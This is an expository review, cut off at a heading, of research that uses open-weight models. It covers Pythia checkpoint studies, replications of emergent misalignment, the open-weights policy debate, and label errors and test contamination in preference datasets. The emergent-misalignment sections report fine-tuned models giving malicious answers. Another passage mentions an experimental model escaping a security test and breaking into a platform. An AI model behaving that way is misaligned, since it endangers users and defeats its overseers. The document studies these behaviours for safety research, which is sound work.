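For some experiments, comparable models are more useful than stronger ones. EleutherAI, a research group, designed its Pythia models to be comparable with each other and was willing to give up some performance for that. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size once on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, all models were trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints per model and a tool that reconstructs the exact training data for each step.

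Language models tend to answer questions more accurately when the terms in them are common in the training data. In one experiment, Biderman and colleagues used the checkpoints to find when this effect appears during training. They gave the models arithmetic problems and trivia questions at successive checkpoints, and counted how often the relevant terms had appeared up to that point. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the link between frequency and accuracy emerged after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent from smaller models.

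Another experiment tested whether models are more likely to memorise text that appears late in training. Biderman and colleagues expected that they would be. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread evenly through training, so developers can't keep a sensitive passage from being memorised by moving it to a different point. Biderman and colleagues suggest putting such passages at the start, so that developers notice any memorisation before they have paid for the whole run.

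Their study of gender bias went further and changed the data. They took a checkpoint from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, which is the last 7%, and resumed from there on the same text in the same order, with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. They did this at four sizes. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also repeated the last 21%. If $B$ is a measure of bias, the effect of the change is

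$$\Delta B = B(\theta_{\text{swapped}}) - B(\theta_{\text{original}}),$$

where both sets of weights $\theta$ descend from the same checkpoint. The models share their earlier training, their settings and the order of their data, so the pronouns are the only deliberate difference. Comparing two models trained on different collections of text would not isolate the pronouns in this way.

The swap reduced stereotyped answers at every model size on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links pronouns to stereotypical occupations. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite, which is still a bias. Scores on another test, CrowS-Pairs, also fell, though they were noisy throughout training. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

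This is good evidence that the pronouns in late pretraining data affect scores on these two tests. It's weaker evidence about bias in actual use, because neither test was designed for models that generate text and Biderman and colleagues had to adapt both.

### Emergent misalignment: from a closed model to open ones

Outsiders have also used open models to investigate a safety problem first reported in a closed one. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, written without any warning to the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a behavior Betley's group named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that advised users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

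The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of about 20% on eight questions that Betley's group picked because they showed interesting behaviour, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Training on secure code did not produce the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that adding an educational explanation to the same insecure code removed most of it, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

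OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-4o but not inspect its weights, so finding the cause required another model. Later in 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues rebuilt the effect in small open models, using harmful advice in place of code. Their standard recipe has 6,000 examples per subject, and other groups have reused it. It relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

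$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so at rank $r = 32$ they contain 262,144 numbers together, one sixty-fourth as many. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Turner's group and others were able to produce emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 correction, which contains 8,192 numbers for a matrix of this size.

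Students can run an experiment this small. In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues describe how four people used dangerous medical advice to reproduce the effect in small open models, as their project for the final week of a training course.

#### Replications in 2026

Larger replications produced more complicated results. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They trained a second version of each on secure code so that they could subtract any damage caused by fine-tuning itself. They gave the models 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how the speaker would treat someone who had betrayed them, and had another model score the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

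GPT-4o showed the effect again, with an average gap of 2.38 points between the secure and insecure versions. Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Three more showed it with one seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they tested became misaligned. This helps explain why the earlier groups had succeeded with small models. But bad medical advice is closer in subject to questions about harm than insecure code is, so some of this misalignment may not be very "emergent".

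Other results on insecure code fit this pattern. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment in all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5). *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that, among Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, insecure code has the effect only in versions specialised for programming.

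Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, training eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, using 3,202 test items, and excluded items on the same subject as the training data. If a model misbehaves at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after, its score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the share of the remaining room for misbehaviour that training used up. A rise from 10% to 28%, for example, gives 0.2. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the scores ran from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its score may reflect incompetence. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

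Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67. The two results are compatible because Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation comes mostly from models above 200 billion parameters, and the largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion.

The broader test also detected changes that the original one missed. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

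Small details of the training data also matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment and then seemed to reverse it with a handful of good examples. Most of the reversal came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

#### What access to the weights added

Because Schreiber and Goldstein trained the open models themselves, they could save a checkpoint every five steps. Misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and was not yet measurably misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task. Early stopping did not work for medical advice, where misalignment appeared as the model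 learned the task.

They could not try this on GPT-4o because OpenAI's service does not provide intermediate checkpoints. They lowered the learning rate instead, which cut the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56.

Open weights also let researchers look for the cause inside the model. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, $h$. A simple way to find a direction associated with misalignment is to average these lists over misaligned responses, average them over aligned ones, and subtract:

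$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{misaligned}} - \bar{h}_{\text{aligned}}.$$

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) estimates a direction for each fine-tuned model from contrasts of this kind. Researchers test whether a direction $d$ causes the behaviour by adding it to the model's activity, or removing it, and seeing whether the answers change. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) concludes that a "persona" direction plays a causal role in Qwen2.5 models. Its experiments included transplanting the direction into another model.

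*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) helps explain why narrow training has such a broad effect. It found that a model can learn to give bad advice on just one subject if training includes a KL penalty like the one in RLHF. But the general solution fits the training data better and holds up better when the model is perturbed, so ordinary training tends to find it.

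*An Emergent Mirage*, however, reports only limited support for a stable internal signature of emergent misalignment. Testing for such a signature requires access to a model's internals, so nobody outside OpenAI could have run these tests on GPT-4o.

### Can small models tell us about frontier systems?

Many of these experiments use models far weaker than the ones people worry about. Some behaviours may appear only in larger models, and emergent misalignment from training on insecure code seems to be one of them. A group that ran this experiment only on an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model would probably have found little and might have concluded that such training was safe.

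But open models are no longer necessarily small or far behind. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months between the best open and closed models on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mozilla also calculated a lag of 4.4 months based on how long a software task AI agents can complete. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities. Mozilla's figures date from 1 September, and the gap widens whenever a closed laboratory releases a better model.

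These figures compare the best models on each side, and a small group may not be able to run the best open one. Mozilla finds that the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top model on Artificial Analysis's general index, and the best that fits on one GPU scores 23 points below it. Hosted training services can help with fine-tuning, and the researchers who fine-tuned the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 used one called Tinker. But recording a model's internal activity still requires hardware that can run the model.

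Two models that are close in capability may still have had different safety training. Closed developers disclose little about theirs, so a result from Kimi K3 may not hold for Claude even if the two score equally well on tests. Small open models are most useful for developing methods and working out mechanisms, which researchers then have to check on larger models. Emergent misalignment, however, was first found in a leading closed model, and researchers then used small open models to study it at lower cost.

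### Weights cannot be recalled

The access that helps researchers also helps people who want to misuse a model. Hedlin writes that users can often remove an open model's safeguards easily, and that a developer can't recall a downloaded copy. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning, sometimes on harmless data, made models less likely to refuse harmful requests. Closed models with a fine-tuning service, such as GPT-4o, share some of this weakness, but the company can shut the service down.

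The argument over releasing weights intensified in the autumn of 2026. Most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese, and Washington had recently considered banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. AI safety was expected to be on the agenda when Presidents Trump and Xi met in late September. Some safety experts predicted that a ban would come soon.

Hedlin opposes a US ban on open models because it would leave Chinese models in circulation and American developers would lose their influence over how safe open models are. Hedlin wants the government to pay for American open models that meet safety standards, and to support research on safeguards that users can't easily remove. The plan depends on making such safeguards work, which is difficult.

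In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, researchers gave Hall other reasons to keep weights available. Hanna Foerster of the University of Cambridge said that academics who study offensive hacking struggle to get special access to closed models. Hugging Face had a similar problem that summer, after an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into its platform. The company first tried commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that restricting American developers would keep comparable models from malicious users elsewhere.

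Stoica's argument is persuasive for models no more capable than those already available. It is much weaker for models that go well beyond them, because releasing those would itself make the new capability available to everyone. Pythia, Zephyr and Olmo 3 are clearly in the first category, and the worry about misuse is a poor reason to withhold models like them. That worry is strongest for the largest open-weight models, which researchers also need to test whether results from small models hold at scale.

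## Errors and value choices inherited from earlier datasets

Hugging Face could train Zephyr in a few hours because UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores were already available to download. Some of those scores were wrong, and the errors carried over into Zephyr's preference pairs.

### The UltraFeedback scoring error

Each answer has four ratings from 1 to 5 and an overall score out of 10 that GPT-4 gave with its critique. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) explains that Hugging Face used the overall score to pick the chosen answer.

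Argilla, a company that makes tools for labelling and inspecting data, found the fault by reading examples. Its staff sorted the pairs by the chosen answer's score, highest first, and noticed that some of the top answers were poor. They then compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques and found that the critiques of these answers were very negative, although the recorded scores were very high, usually 10.

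Argilla soon identified hundreds of such cases, and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. It reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers and told the Hugging Face team. The error affected at most 3% of the dataset's roughly 64,000 prompts, but because the pairing rule takes the highest score, an answer wrongly given a 10 almost always becomes the chosen one. The finished pair doesn't include the critique, so the error isn't visible there, and DPO then trains the model to make the bad answer more likely relative to a better one.

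Argilla rebuilt the pairs without waiting for corrected scores. It used the average of the four ratings, which a mistake in any single rating can change by at most one point. The chosen answer changed for about half of the prompts. Argilla then used Zephyr's training recipe and the new pairs to train Notus, a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval. The Hugging Face team ran its own experiment to check the new way of making pairs.

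An error in 3% of prompts can't explain a change in half of them, so most of the changes must come from the switch to a different rule. In an invented record that illustrates this, the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt.

| Answer | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: blot, rinse in cold water, wash with detergent | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 | 7 |
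| B: a longer, friendlier guide with one tip that doesn't work | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 8 |
| C: "Try cold water." | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.50 | 5 |
| D: iron the shirt while the stain is wet | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.50 | 10 |

GPT-4's critique of D warns that heat will set the stain, so the 10 is a mistake. Under Hugging Face's rule, D is still the chosen answer, and any answer the rule could reject is better. If someone corrects D's overall score to 1, B becomes the chosen answer under that rule. Under Argilla's rule, the chosen answer is A. Changing the chosen answer from D to B fixes an error, but changing it from B to A reflects a different view of how much one false tip matters.

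Argilla left open which rule would work better once the scores were right. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two rules on a version of the dataset that Argilla had cleaned. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO and averaged its scores over six test categories. The model scored 56.8 before this training, 60.3 with pairs made from the overall score and 61.0 with pairs made from the averaged ratings. They don't say whether the overall scores in that version had been corrected, so some of the 0.7-point gap could still come from the error.

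The 0.7-point gap is small, but it equals the average advantage of PPO over DPO that Ivison and colleagues measured across five datasets. Anyone who compares two training methods using differently built pairs could therefore mistake an effect of the pairs for an effect of the method.

### Looking for wrong labels in HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has no written critiques to check its labels against. The low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers suggests that many labels are doubtful, but not which ones. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for the doubtful ones by having reward models vote. This group, based mainly at Fudan University, trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the examples in a different order, and computed for every pair the average score gap

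$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big[r_m(x,y^+) - r_m(x,y^-)\big].$$

A large positive value means that the models scored the chosen answer well above the rejected one. In one pair with a value of 9.16, the chosen answer refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected answer supplies it. A value near zero means that the models scored the two answers almost equally. The value was 0.003 for a pair in which a user wanted help with a running routine and both answers asked nearly identical questions about what kind of running or programme the user had in mind. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the value was negative, so on average the models scored the rejected answer higher even though they had been trained on the label.

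Wang, Zheng and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to label the validation set, which the reward models had not trained on. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps.

Next they sorted the training data by gap, split it into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, and models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. When the group swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the lowest 20% and trained again, the new models did much better.

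This experiment is less conclusive than it looks. The group selected the lowest 20% because those labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, and most of the validation labels follow the same pattern. Training on the contradictory labels was therefore bound to give poor results, and reversing them was bound to help, even if every one was the sincere and considered choice of a minority. GPT-4's disagreement with the labels is better evidence of error because it comes from outside the dataset, though its judgments may reflect the majority's taste.

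The group also tried a gentler treatment called label smoothing, which treats a label as probably right instead of certainly right. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the chosen answer is better, the loss becomes

$$-(1-\alpha)\log p - \alpha\log(1-p).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $p = 0.9$, a score gap of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a model can keep widening the gap to fit a mistaken label. Reward models trained with flipping or smoothing made the later reinforcement learning more stable. GPT-4 also preferred the resulting assistants' replies to harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests for help was smaller.

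#### The 39% estimate

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a later, higher estimate in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They checked five datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags items when a classifier's predictions confidently contradict their labels, and it flagged 39.0% of HH-RLHF.

The 39% is probably a share of single answers rather than pairs, because Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the number of pairs, and their method scores each answer separately. Each answer was probably labelled good if it won its comparison and bad if it lost. But whether an answer wins depends on the other answer in the pair. An answer that beat a terrible one may be worse than an answer that lost to an excellent one, and a classifier that scores one answer at a time can't take this into account. It will contradict many labels that are correct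 as comparisons.

The other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. All three include ratings of individual answers. Only SHP, a collection of paired Reddit replies, had a higher rate (47.8%) than HH-RLHF. So HH-RLHF's 39% probably reflects the format of the data as well as its quality, and it isn't comparable with the quarter of pairs whose labels the reward models contradicted.

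#### Disagreement without error

Both methods measure how well a label fits the other labels, and a label can fit badly without being a mistake. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) reports a close reading of some HH-RLHF examples and lists six sources of unreliability. In some cases, annotators agreed about what was wrong with an answer but not about how serious it was. In others, the two answers took a question in completely different directions, and which was better depended on personal details about the user that nobody had. Sometimes both answers were bad, but crowdworkers had no way to record this and had to pick one more or less at random.

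A label that looks wrong may have come from a careless click, an annotator's stricter standard, or a forced choice between two bad answers. The released file does not show which, and reversing the label makes sense only if it was a careless click.

### Why random errors do less damage than systematic ones

Reward models can still work when a quarter of the labels in their training data are doubtful. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in randomly selected pairs, using four datasets and four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy held up well until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels. With 30% flipped, 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model kept between 85% and 95% of their best accuracy.

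Some algebra explains why. Suppose judges prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability $p$, and someone then flips each label with probability $q$. The probability that the data favours $i$ becomes

$$p' = (1-q)\,p + q\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2q)\left(p - \tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $q$ is below one half, the flips weaken the preference without reversing it, so $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. With $q = 0.3$, a 90% preference becomes a 66% preference, and a reward model with enough data will still score the right answer higher. Shen and colleagues saw this weakening in their models, whose predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 as they added noise.

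Accuracy doesn't reflect this loss of confidence because it measures only which answer scores higher. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between the scores. In the example, the best-fitting gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66, so the reward model has less influence relative to the KL penalty, and developers would have to adjust the penalty to get the same effect.

The remaining combination, Llama 2 7B trained on HH-RLHF, kept only 78.9% of its accuracy. A model that scored 70% before the flips would now score about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with. Under the formula, if a quarter of the labels were already wrong at random, randomly flipping 30% of all labels would multiply the original preference's distance from 50% by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, reducing a 90% preference to 58%.

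The reassuring part of this result applies only to errors that are equally likely everywhere. In the UltraFeedback fault, $q$ was close to 1 for answers that GPT-4 had criticised harshly but that carried a score of 10, and close to 0 elsewhere. For those answers, $1-2q$ is negative, so the preference reverses. Collecting more data with the same fault doesn't help, since the new labels are wrong in the same direction. If errors are concentrated on one behaviour, an overall error rate of 3% can therefore harm that behaviour more than a random error rate of 30%.

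### Values that the labels settle

Even a dataset without mistakes reflects somebody's priorities. When a developer turns several ratings $s_1, \dots, s_4$ into one verdict, the chosen answer is the one with the highest

$$\sum_k w_k s_k,$$

and the weights $w_k$ say how much each quality matters. Argilla's averages give each a weight of one quarter. In the wine example, that puts A ahead of B by 4.50 to 4.25. If helpfulness counted three times as much as each of the other qualities, B would win by 4.50 to 4.33. Both rules are reasonable, but a group that downloads only the finished pairs has already accepted one of them.

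A quality that nobody rated has zero weight. In 2026, *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 randomly chosen pairs from a version of UltraFeedback that records one verdict per prompt. Three scorers each picked the better answer in every pair.

| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's verdict |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, a general-purpose reward model | 74.6% |
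| The safety score from ArmoRM-8B | 45.2% |

*Helpful or Safe?* takes this as a sign that the labels reflect a particular trade-off between helpfulness and safety, not a universal standard of quality. The direction of the trade-off is less certain. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so 45.2% is only just distinguishable from the 50% that unrelated scorers would produce. Many UltraFeedback prompts presumably raise no safety issue, so they give little basis for scoring one answer as safer than another. The result is good evidence that the labels don't track safety, but weak evidence that they favour unsafe answers. Either way, these pairs are unsuitable for training a model to be safer.

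Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train the same model, which had a safety score of 91.8, on each of 14 preference datasets. HH-RLHF raised the score to 93.1. Two datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare models' answers, lowered it to 67.3 and 58.1. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. The votes may accurately record what the volunteers liked, but a group that used them to get more human data could still lower its assistant's safety score by about a third.

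HH-RLHF's crowdworkers mostly relied on their own judgement. Written guidelines would at least have let others see which values they applied. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) studies annotators' latitude as a form of discretion, and compares how human annotators, reward models and language models use it.

### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, asked whether individual annotators are consistent with themselves, rather than with other people or with models. They couldn't use HH-RLHF for this because it doesn't identify who made each judgement. Instead they used PRISM, in which people score models' answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. In both datasets, the same person sometimes rated nearly the same thing more than once.

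A pair of ratings counted as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated two versions of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt and answer were identical. They judged that in 25 of them the annotator had no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed an opinion on the spot and weighed the considerations differently each time. Someone who rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model might have found it balanced on one day and evasive on another. Only four looked like errors in doing the task. These are interpretations, because nobody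 asked the annotators what they were thinking.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Random inconsistency would mostly weaken the signal, as in the flipping experiment, but this inconsistency shifted ratings in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

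Part of this link may be arithmetic, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering for consistency would also select raters by how strict they are. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's still an open question whether filtering would produce better reward models. Consistent raters may also be judging different things. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass every repeat test.

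### Do cleaning methods work?

Researchers have proposed many automatic ways to find and treat bad labels. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 of them on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored the resulting models' answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average scores for two ways of finding suspect pairs. "Reward gap", the Fudan group's method, uses eight reward models trained on the dataset itself. "Majority vote" uses six public reward models and flags a pair as suspect when more than half of them score the rejected answer higher.

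| Treatment of suspect pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs marked by majority vote gave the best average score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than flipping them. Flipping by reward gap, which had helped the Fudan group's reward models, produced a worse HH-RLHF assistant than no cleaning did. This shows that flipping doesn't reliably help, though it doesn't refute the earlier result, because the two experiments used different models and training methods.

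Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked, and many had poor prompts. Some users only said hello. Others asked for product descriptions without giving information about the products, and the models responded with generic or made-up text. Neither answer to such a prompt is worth learning from, so flipping the label doesn't help. Some of the marked labels were also correct, and flipping them introduced errors.

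Cleaning doesn't always help. On UltraFeedback, only three of the 13 methods raised the average score, one of them by just 0.005. Yeh and Li also report how often GPT-4o judged the new assistant's answers to be at least as good as the old one's. Almost all the methods score above 50%, but ties count as successes, so two equally good assistants would also score above 50%.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that nobody has a set of true labels to check against, so they can't say how many of the removed labels were wrong or how many wrong ones remain. Because the winning method uses reward models to choose the data and another reward model to score the result, some of its advantage may come from biases the reward models share. If a minority of annotators sincerely wanted something else, a majority vote would remove their judgements, and the score would probably go up.

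### Corrected copies

When someone corrects a public dataset, the old version stays online beside the new one, and the two often have almost the same name. Argilla's Hugging Face collection *preference datasets for dpo* includes three versions of UltraFeedback, and the version used to train Zephyr is a fourth.

| Version | How it picks the chosen answer | Rejected answers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
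| UltraFeedback Binarized (Zephyr) | Highest overall score | One at random | None |
| ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences (Notus) | Highest average rating | One at random | None |
| ultrafeedback-binarized-preferences-cleaned | Highest average rating | One at random | Leaves out prompts from the TruthfulQA test |
| A further version of the cleaned set | Highest average rating | All of them, in separate pairs | Leaves out prompts from the TruthfulQA test |

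When a paper reports training on "binarized UltraFeedback", the name could refer to any of these versions. Some groups also make their own changes. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, for example, starts from the Zephyr version and replaces GPT-4's preferences with those of PairRM, a small model that compares answers.

The overall scores are still in use too. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains on the Zephyr version and describes the pairing rule, but doesn't specify whether the underlying scores are the corrected ones. Pan and colleagues treat UltraFeedback's overall score as the truth when they test their method for handling noisy labels. If their copy predates the correction, some of their "true" labels contradict GPT-4's critiques.

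Most of this confusion is avoidable. Hugging Face gives every revision of a dataset an identifier, so authors can state which version of a file they used and how they made pairs from it. People who correct a dataset can also add information without overwriting the original. Wang, Zheng and colleagues released HH-RLHF with their estimates of preference strength added, which lets later researchers decide whether a weak label is a mistake or a minority opinion.

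## Test questions that leak into training data

Argilla's later versions of UltraFeedback leave out the prompts that came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model trained on a test's questions may score well without being more truthful. Researchers call test material in training data "contamination". It is harder to spot than a wrong label because the affected records can be good training examples that cause problems only when somebody runs the test.

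### Searching for shared runs of words

The standard check compares the wording of training prompts and test prompts, and flags any pair that shares a run of seven or more identical words. Lambert, posting as natolambert in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, used a script of this kind. For a training prompt $a$ and a test prompt $b$, it computes

$$s(a,b) = \sum_{g} c_a(g)\,c_b(g),$$

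where $g$ stands for every possible run of seven to 13 words and $c_a(g)$ is the number of times the run occurs in $a$. Any score above zero counts as a match. The script ignores capital letters, punctuation and one-character words. If two prompts share one unbroken stretch of $n$ words, and $n$ is at least 13, the stretch contains $n-6$ runs of seven words, $n-7$ runs of eight, and so on down to $n-12$ runs of 13. The score is then normally $7n-63$.

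Suppose a test contains this question: "A baker sells 12 loaves every morning and 18 every afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in a week? Give your answer as a whole number with no units." The table compares it with three invented training prompts.

| Training prompt | Longest shared run | Score | Is it a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker sells 12 loaves every morning and 18 every afternoon. How many loaves does she sell in a week? | 18 words | 63 | Yes |
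| A train covers 240 km in 3 hours. What is its average speed in km per hour? Give your answer as a whole number with no units. | 9 words | 6 | No |
| Each day a bakery sells a dozen loaves before noon and 18 more after it. What are its sales over seven days? | 2 words | 0 | Yes |

The train question matches only because it ends with the same formatting instruction as the test question. Requiring matches of at least ten words would exclude it, but would also miss leaked questions of nine words or fewer. The bakery question has the same answer as the test question and needs the same arithmetic, yet no sensible minimum would catch it. So someone needs to check each match, and finding no matches doesn't prove that a dataset is clean.

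### TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback

Readers could find the TruthfulQA leak without a script because Cui and colleagues had listed the test among their sources of prompts. GPT-4 scored the answers partly for truthfulness, so training a model on the resulting pairs is close to training it for the test.

In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Lambert warned the maintainers of a Hugging Face leaderboard that Zephyr and a model Ai2 was building had both been trained on TruthfulQA prompts in UltraFeedback, which probably inflated their scores. A maintainer asked for a list of models to flag, but the thread doesn't contain one, and the maintainer eventually closed the discussion for inactivity.

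Argilla's Notus was trained on the same prompts, and so is any model that uses the Zephyr version of the data, unless its developers filter them out.

Lambert didn't measure the boost. Someone could measure it by comparing a model trained on Argilla's pairs with the TruthfulQA prompts included to one trained with them removed. Until someone does, a TruthfulQA score from a model in this family is poor evidence of honesty. The leak is no reason to doubt Zephyr's scores on tests with different questions, such as MT-Bench.

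### RewardBench in the Skywork preference data

The second leak was much less obvious. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of about 82,000 preference pairs that the Chinese company Skywork assembled entirely from public datasets, partly so that others could reproduce its work. A reward model trained on this collection ranked first on RewardBench.

About 73% of the pairs came from datasets made with a method called Magpie. A developer gives an assistant model only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model continues the text by generating a message that a user might send, then answers it. Among the original Magpie Ultra and Pro subsets, the one made with the largest model used Llama 3.1 405B to write both the prompts and the answers. Skywork took 27,785 pairs from that subset.

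Lambert hadn't expected prompts made this way to overlap with a benchmark, but the script found many matches.

| Part of RewardBench | Matches | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 297 | Rust 53; JavaScript, Java, Python and Go 50 each; C++ 44 |
| Mathematics | 233 | One subset |
| Requests to refuse | 65 | Dangerous 32; offensive 31; XSTest 2 |
| General chat | 42 | AlpacaEval 11, 11 and 10; MT-Bench 5 and 5 |
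| Following instructions (LLMBar) | 36 | 12, 12, 5, 5 and 2 |

The counts add up to 673, but the number of distinct leaked questions is probably much smaller. The script handles each of Skywork's sources separately, so it can count the same test prompt more than once. The coding counts are also nearly equal across six languages, which suggests that about 50 problems matched in every translation. Some of the 673 may also be harmless, because the script counts any shared run of seven words as a match.

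The strongest matches are hard to dismiss. The top one, a guessing game about the user's personality, scored 2,128, exactly the score of an unbroken 313-word match. The next two, both beginning "I want you to act as", scored 350 and 294, equivalent to unbroken matches of 59 and 51 words.

#### How the prompts got there

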